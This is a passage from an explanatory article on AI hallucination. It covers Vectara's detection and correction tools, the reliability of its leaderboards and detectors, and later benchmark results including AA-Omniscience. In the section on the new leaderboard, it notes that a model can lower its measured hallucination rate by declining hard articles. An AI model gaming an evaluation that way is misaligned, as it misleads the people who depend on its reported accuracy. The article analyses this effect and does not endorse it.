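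Awadallah's exam explanation is better than his other one, and it weakens his case for a fixed floor. If models guess because training rewards guessing, changing the reward can lower the hallucination rate. How low it goes depends partly on how often users will accept no answer. The same is true of summaries, where a model can abstain by leaving out a detail.

### The remedy

Vectara's product applies several safeguards in order, beginning with retrieval. A model called Boomerang finds the passages, and another, Slingshot, sorts them. Customers can add their own rules, such as ranking a new personnel policy above an old one. Awadallah told Turing Post that the order of the passages matters because language models pay less attention to the middle of a long prompt.

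Retrieval can also bring in bad sources. Awadallah's example was Google's search assistant, which told someone to glue cheese to a pizza because it found a joke on Reddit. He called this a fault in the data, not a hallucination. The citations in Vectara's answers help people find such faults.

The next safeguard is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job. Vectara made its writing model, Mockingbird, by fine-tuning Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. "When it gets the answer wrong, we slap it on its hand," Awadallah said, so the model learns to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and his colleagues want benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, and Vectara applies that penalty during training. Awadallah said that Mockingbird, with good retrieval and sorting, reached a hallucination rate of about 0.8 percent, which is no better than the general-purpose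 models he had just praised.

HHEM then compares the answer with the retrieved passages. If it finds a likely hallucination, a second model, the Hallucination Corrector, tries to correct the text, and a person reviews whatever it cannot fix. Awadallah calls a system that monitors a model this way a guardian agent. A bottle manufacturer that uses Vectara gave its factory workers an app that explains how to repair the machines. When the system predicts that it will hallucinate, the app tells the worker to call a technician.

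The corrector makes the smallest change needed to make the text agree with the source, and it explains each change. It has to rely on the source instead of general knowledge. In VentureBeat's *Beyond detection*, Suleman Kazi, who works on machine learning at Vectara, gave the example of a science fiction novel in which the sky is red. A corrector that relied on general knowledge would change the sky to blue.

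### Tests of the corrector

Vectara (2025) launched the corrector on 13 May and said it consistently brought the hallucination rates of models with fewer than 7 billion parameters below 1 percent. SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025) reported a rate of about 0.9 percent in the company's initial testing. By Vectara's figures, a small model with the corrector hallucinates about as often as the best large models do without it.

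Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes the company's first experiments in more detail. The researchers took summaries written by 15 models from the leaderboard, passed them through a correction model, and scored them with HHEM before and after. The weakest models generally improved most. On a separate collection of naturally occurring hallucinations, the GPT models' summaries were mostly faithful already and kept their high scores after correction.

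The correction model had trouble with summaries that were mostly invented. One source sentence only named the director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A*. Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small model, summarized it with a made-up plot in which a student looks for love on a dating website after her boyfriend leaves her. The correction model deleted the mention of the boyfriend but left in the dating website. Vectara explained that the model usually made minimal edits rather than deleting large pieces of text.

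The weakness of scoring these experiments with HHEM is that any invention it misses counts as a success. Vectara's *HCMBench* describes a better test, which uses four public data sets and takes a majority vote of three automatic judges, two of them developed outside the company. It also checks how closely the edited text resembles the original, since a corrector could otherwise score well by deleting nearly everything. Vectara reports that both versions of its corrector beat the unedited text "by a great margin". However, all three judges are language models and can make the same mistakes.

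Evidence from outside Vectara suggests that correction removes most hallucinations but also introduces some errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports on a similar loop of detection and correction for questions about heart disease. An audit found 284 hallucinations in the first drafts. In the final answers, 49 genuine errors remained among the claims that the checker had rejected. By these counts, errors fell nearly sixfold, though the paper describes the reduction as roughly tenfold. Another 27 of the rejected claims had been correct. In a closer look at 160 cases, the audit found 15 in which the system had rewritten a correct claim into an error after the checker rejected it.

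### What gets past the checks

An accurate checker can still harm good answers. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 0.8 percent of them, or 80, are wrong. The checker catches 90 percent of the wrong answers and falsely flags 5 percent of the right ones.

| | Flagged and withheld | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Right answers | 496 | 9,424 | 9,920 |
| Total | 568 | 9,432 | 10,000 |

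Users now receive 8 wrong answers in 9,432, or less than 0.1 percent, which is well below Awadallah's floor for models on their own. The system also withholds 496 good answers. A reviewer who reads the flagged answers will find nothing wrong with seven out of eight. If the system sends them to a corrector first, the corrector will mostly work on text that needs no correction, which is where the cardiology system did some of its damage.

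These assumptions are generous, as they give the detector a balanced accuracy of 92.5 percent. *FaithBench*, a collection of summaries labeled by human experts, contains cases on which leading detectors had disagreed, and most of those detectors scored near 50 percent on them. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that a newer Vectara detector scored about 78 percent on that collection and about 85 percent on three other sets. In the example, a detector that caught 85 percent of the wrong answers and falsely flagged 15 percent of the right ones would miss 12 errors and withhold 1,488 good answers.

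### "Never go away"

In the May 2025 article that The Star reprinted, Awadallah said that language models "will always hallucinate" despite "our best efforts" and that "That will never go away." About a week later, Vectara launched its Hallucination Corrector. The product is compatible with his remark because it changes what users see after a model has produced its answer. When the host of the Stack Overflow podcast asked whether Vectara had achieved zero hallucination, Awadallah said it had not and that the company was "suppressing" it: "The hallucinations are happening, it's just we're catching them." In the example above, the user sees 8 of the 80 errors that the model still makes.

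He had gone further a moment earlier, saying that detection could "remove that 0.8%", which would require a detector that misses nothing. Vectara's marketing has the same problem. The product documentation page *Hallucination correction* promises "reducing or eliminating hallucinations", and the podcast Eye On A.I.'s *#264 Amr Awadallah* (2025) described his company's mission as making AI "Hallucination-Free".

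His forecast also suits his business. He called an error rate of 0.5 percent "amazing" for consumer applications but unacceptable for a medical diagnosis or a legal brief, and Vectara sells its checks to companies in medicine, law and finance. If model developers could get well below 0.5 percent on their own, fewer of those customers would need a guardian agent. Awadallah was open about part of this commercial interest, telling Turing Post that Vectara gives HHEM away to attract developers who may later buy the full platform. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, which has its own reason to present hallucination as a problem that better benchmarks could reduce.

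## Harder tests and the forecast, late 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, eight months after Awadallah recorded his forecast of a 0.5 percent floor, Vectara replaced the test he seems to have based it on. The best models had such similar scores on the old leaderboard that they were hard to tell apart. The old test was also too small to measure such small differences reliably. Out of about a thousand summaries, 0.5 percent is five failures and 0.9 percent is nine, a difference that can easily be due to chance.

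### The new leaderboard

The new test has 7,731 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology. The longest are 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words. Half of the articles in the old test had fewer than about 217 words, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025), a paper written mostly by Vectara researchers. Vectara classes just over half of the new articles as complex. Its example is a passage from a technical manual that explains which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up.

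The instructions are also stricter. The model must use only the passage, avoid inference and keep the summary under 20 percent of the original's length, so turning one sentence into a paragraph, as PaLM-Chat did in 2023, would now break the rules. The instructions also include a sentence for the model to use when it cannot summarize a text.

In 2023, Vectara compared models only on articles that all of them had summarized. It now scores each model on whichever articles that model summarized, and it publishes an answer rate, the share of articles the model did not decline. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by declining hard articles. For example, a model that would hallucinate on 4 percent of simple articles and 12 percent of complex ones would have a rate of about 8 percent if it summarized everything. If it declined every complex article, its hallucination rate would fall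 to 4 percent and its answer rate to about 50 percent. Vectara's main launch chart limited this effect by leaving out models with answer rates below 95 percent.

When the leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 percent. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, hallucinated 13.6 percent of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10 percent. These results are for the models of late 2025, and Vectara has since updated the leaderboard.

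### Why 3.3 percent does not settle the forecast

The rates rose when the test changed, so the increase doesn't mean that models got worse. Vectara retested many models from the old leaderboard, and the rates at the top were much higher than before.

Vectara attributes the rise to harder articles. Its results partly support this, because models failed more often on complex articles than on simple ones and generally more often on long articles than on short ones. But Vectara also changed the detector from HHEM-2.1-Open, a free version, to a commercial version that DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* identifies as HHEM-2.3. Because the articles, instructions and detector all changed at once, the launch results cannot show how much of the rise came from each.

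Awadallah made his forecast when the best models had error rates of 0.8 to 0.9 percent on short articles. The 3.3 percent rate on long and technical articles is not evidence for or against a floor, because harder articles would produce more errors whether or not one exists. A future model that scored 0.2 percent on the new test would be strong evidence against his forecast, provided the detector was catching most errors. High error rates can never confirm his forecast that models would not beat 0.5 percent, because he set no end date for it.

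The larger test reduces the effect of chance. At a true rate of 0.5 percent, about 39 of the 7,731 summaries would fail, and chance would usually move the measured rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. The detector's mistakes are a bigger problem, and testing more articles will not remove them.

### How much depends on the judge

Tamber and colleagues built a different detector, FaithJudge, partly because of HHEM's weaknesses. FaithJudge is the newer Vectara detector that scored about 78 percent on FaithBench, a collection of 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models. Annotators marked the unsupported passages as unwanted, benign (true, but absent from the article) or questionable.

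FaithJudge uses these marks as worked examples. To judge a new summary, it gives a language model, normally OpenAI's o3-mini, the article, other models' summaries of it and the annotators' marks on those summaries. The model then decides whether the new summary contains a hallucination. The drawback is that FaithJudge works only on articles whose summaries people have already marked.

To test FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues hid the marks on one summary, showed the judge the other nine with their marks, and compared its verdict with the annotators'. With benign and questionable cases excluded, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean summaries, a balanced accuracy of 84 percent. Without the marked examples, o3-mini reached at most 68.8 percent on the same collection.

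HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6 percent when it judged whole summaries, barely better than guessing. Its F1 score, which also depends on how many summaries a detector flags, was 32.9 percent. Together, the two scores imply that it caught about 8 percent of the unwanted hallucinations and flagged almost nothing else. The comparison puts HHEM at a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen articles on which detectors, including HHEM, disagreed. On an older collection of summaries, it scored 76.6 percent.

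Vectara's old leaderboard gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the leaders that Awadallah had in mind in March 2025, a hallucination rate of about 0.7 percent, while FaithJudge gave it 10.2 percent. The two rates are not directly comparable because the detectors were judging different work. FaithJudge's ranking uses FaithBench articles and three sets of tasks from another collection, RAGTruth. The researchers kept only the RAGTruth sources that had led at least one earlier model to hallucinate. The table shows how much Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate varied by task, with o3-mini as the judge throughout.

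| Task | Flagged responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing FaithBench articles | 21 of 72 | 29% |
| Describing a business from structured data | 20 of 150 | 13% |
| Summarizing RAGTruth articles | 10 of 150 | 7% |
| Answering questions from supplied passages | 1 of 139 | 0.7% |
| All tasks | 52 of 511 | 10.2% |

Question answering is the closest of these to what Vectara's customers do, and it has by far the lowest rate, although one failure in 139 is too few for a precise estimate.

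In a second comparison, the researchers isolated the effect of the judge by having three models judge the same 511 responses from each of three systems, with the same marked examples.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 5.7% | 12.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% |

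The judges scored the same responses in each row, yet o3-mini's hallucination rate more than triples from the most lenient judge to the strictest. The ranking hardly changes, with Llama 4 Maverick last under all three judges and only the two leaders, whose rates are close, switching places. Rankings can therefore stay stable even when the rates depend too much on the judge to be meaningful, which matters here because Awadallah's forecast was about a rate.

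These results also affect an earlier explanation for the plateau he saw, that HHEM's false alarms kept the measured rate above zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash's measured rate on the old leaderboard was about 0.7 percent, so false alarms cannot have exceeded that share of its summaries, though they could account for most of it. The FaithBench results suggest that HHEM also missed hallucinations, which would have made the measured rate too low. Because the two kinds of error have opposite effects on the measured rate, a plateau near 0.5 percent would be weak evidence of where the true rate had stopped.

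### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often seemed to hallucinate more than ordinary models on Vectara's tests. Early in 2025 the company measured a hallucination rate of 14.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model its developers had built it from. The high rates of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on the new leaderboard fit the same pattern.

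The New York Times article that The Star reprinted in May 2025 offered two explanations. A model can make a mistake at any step, and the mistakes can build on one another. Training that concentrates on tasks such as mathematics may also make a model worse at other things. A third possibility is that a reasoning model adds more background knowledge and more of its own conclusions, which count as grounded hallucinations even when true. A reasoning model is especially likely to lose points for this on the new leaderboard, which instructs models not to infer.

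Reasoning did not raise the hallucination rate on every test, so the comparison of R1 with V3 is good evidence only about those two models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* gives a selection of results in which the three lowest rates belong to models that can reason before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7 and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 at 9.8. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored 1.5 percent under HHEM but 15.9 percent under FaithJudge. FaithJudge tends to pass additions that are true but missing from the article, which may partly explain the ranking. Its judge, o3-mini, is also a reasoning model and could be lenient towards other reasoning models, though it did not rank its own responses first.

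### Answering from memory

The tests above all supply the source text. One current test of parametric knowledge is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the ambiguous and easy ones. Models answer without documents or search tools, and the prompt includes the instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong.

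One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as no attempt. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

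hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

A wrong answer loses one point, the same penalty that Kalai and his co-authors' rule sets for a confidence threshold of 50 percent. Declining to answer loses nothing, so a model that declined every question would score zero. When the test launched in November 2025, that score would have ranked fourth out of the 36 models tested.

The hallucination rate is quite different from Vectara's. It excludes the questions a model answered correctly and is the share of the rest that the model answered wrongly, so a model that gets 98 of 100 questions right and 2 wrong has a rate of 100 percent.

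By the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 54. The leader a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1, had scored 4.8. The improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The next table shows how four models' responses divide up, calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates.

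| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101.)

Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right of any model, but when it did not have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right but was wrong far less often. Not counting partly right answers, about 24 percent of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with about 7 percent of Carbon's.

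Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, but it left many questions unanswered or incompletely answered. It was not among the top three by net score, so it scored no higher than third-placed Fable's 46, which means it answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

These results fit half of Awadallah's account from 2024. Even the most knowledgeable model lacked the right answer to about a third of these specialist questions, as one would expect if models cannot store everything. But when Gemini 4 Carbon did not know an answer, it mostly abstained instead of guessing. It did so without perfect recall, which supports his later comparison with an exam. However, the prompt explicitly encourages models to abstain, and chatbot users seldom do that, so wrong answers may be more common in ordinary use.

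### Vectara in 2026

Awadallah does not appear to have publicly revised his 0.5 percent estimate in 2026, although he may have given a new figure in a little-noticed talk or interview. His latest known position is the "maybe" he gave Turing Post in mid-2025. Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* credits the announcement of the new leaderboard to Ofer Mendelevitch and an Ahmed Awadallah, not to Amr Awadallah.

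Awadallah's current role at Vectara is unclear. Web Summit's *When AI sounds right but is wrong* (2026), a summary of a talk in Vancouver that May, introduces Tallat Shafaat as Vectara's chief executive and founder and does not mention Awadallah. Web Summit generated the summary with AI from an automatic transcript and advises readers to check important details. The summary is reasonable evidence that Shafaat was speaking for the company, but it does not show whether or when Awadallah stepped down as chief executive.

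Shafaat's emphasis differed from Awadallah's. According to Web Summit, he argued that people often blame the model for failures caused by its context, meaning the documents, permissions and other information that a company's software supplies. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks using software tools) can get worse over time as that information changes, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. It can also call the wrong tool, which may cause a security incident. Vectara still offers guardian agents.

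Vectara sells software for managing context, so this diagnosis suits its business, just as the earlier one did. The diagnosis also covers errors that a summarization leaderboard cannot detect, such as an answer that accurately reflects an outdated personnel policy.
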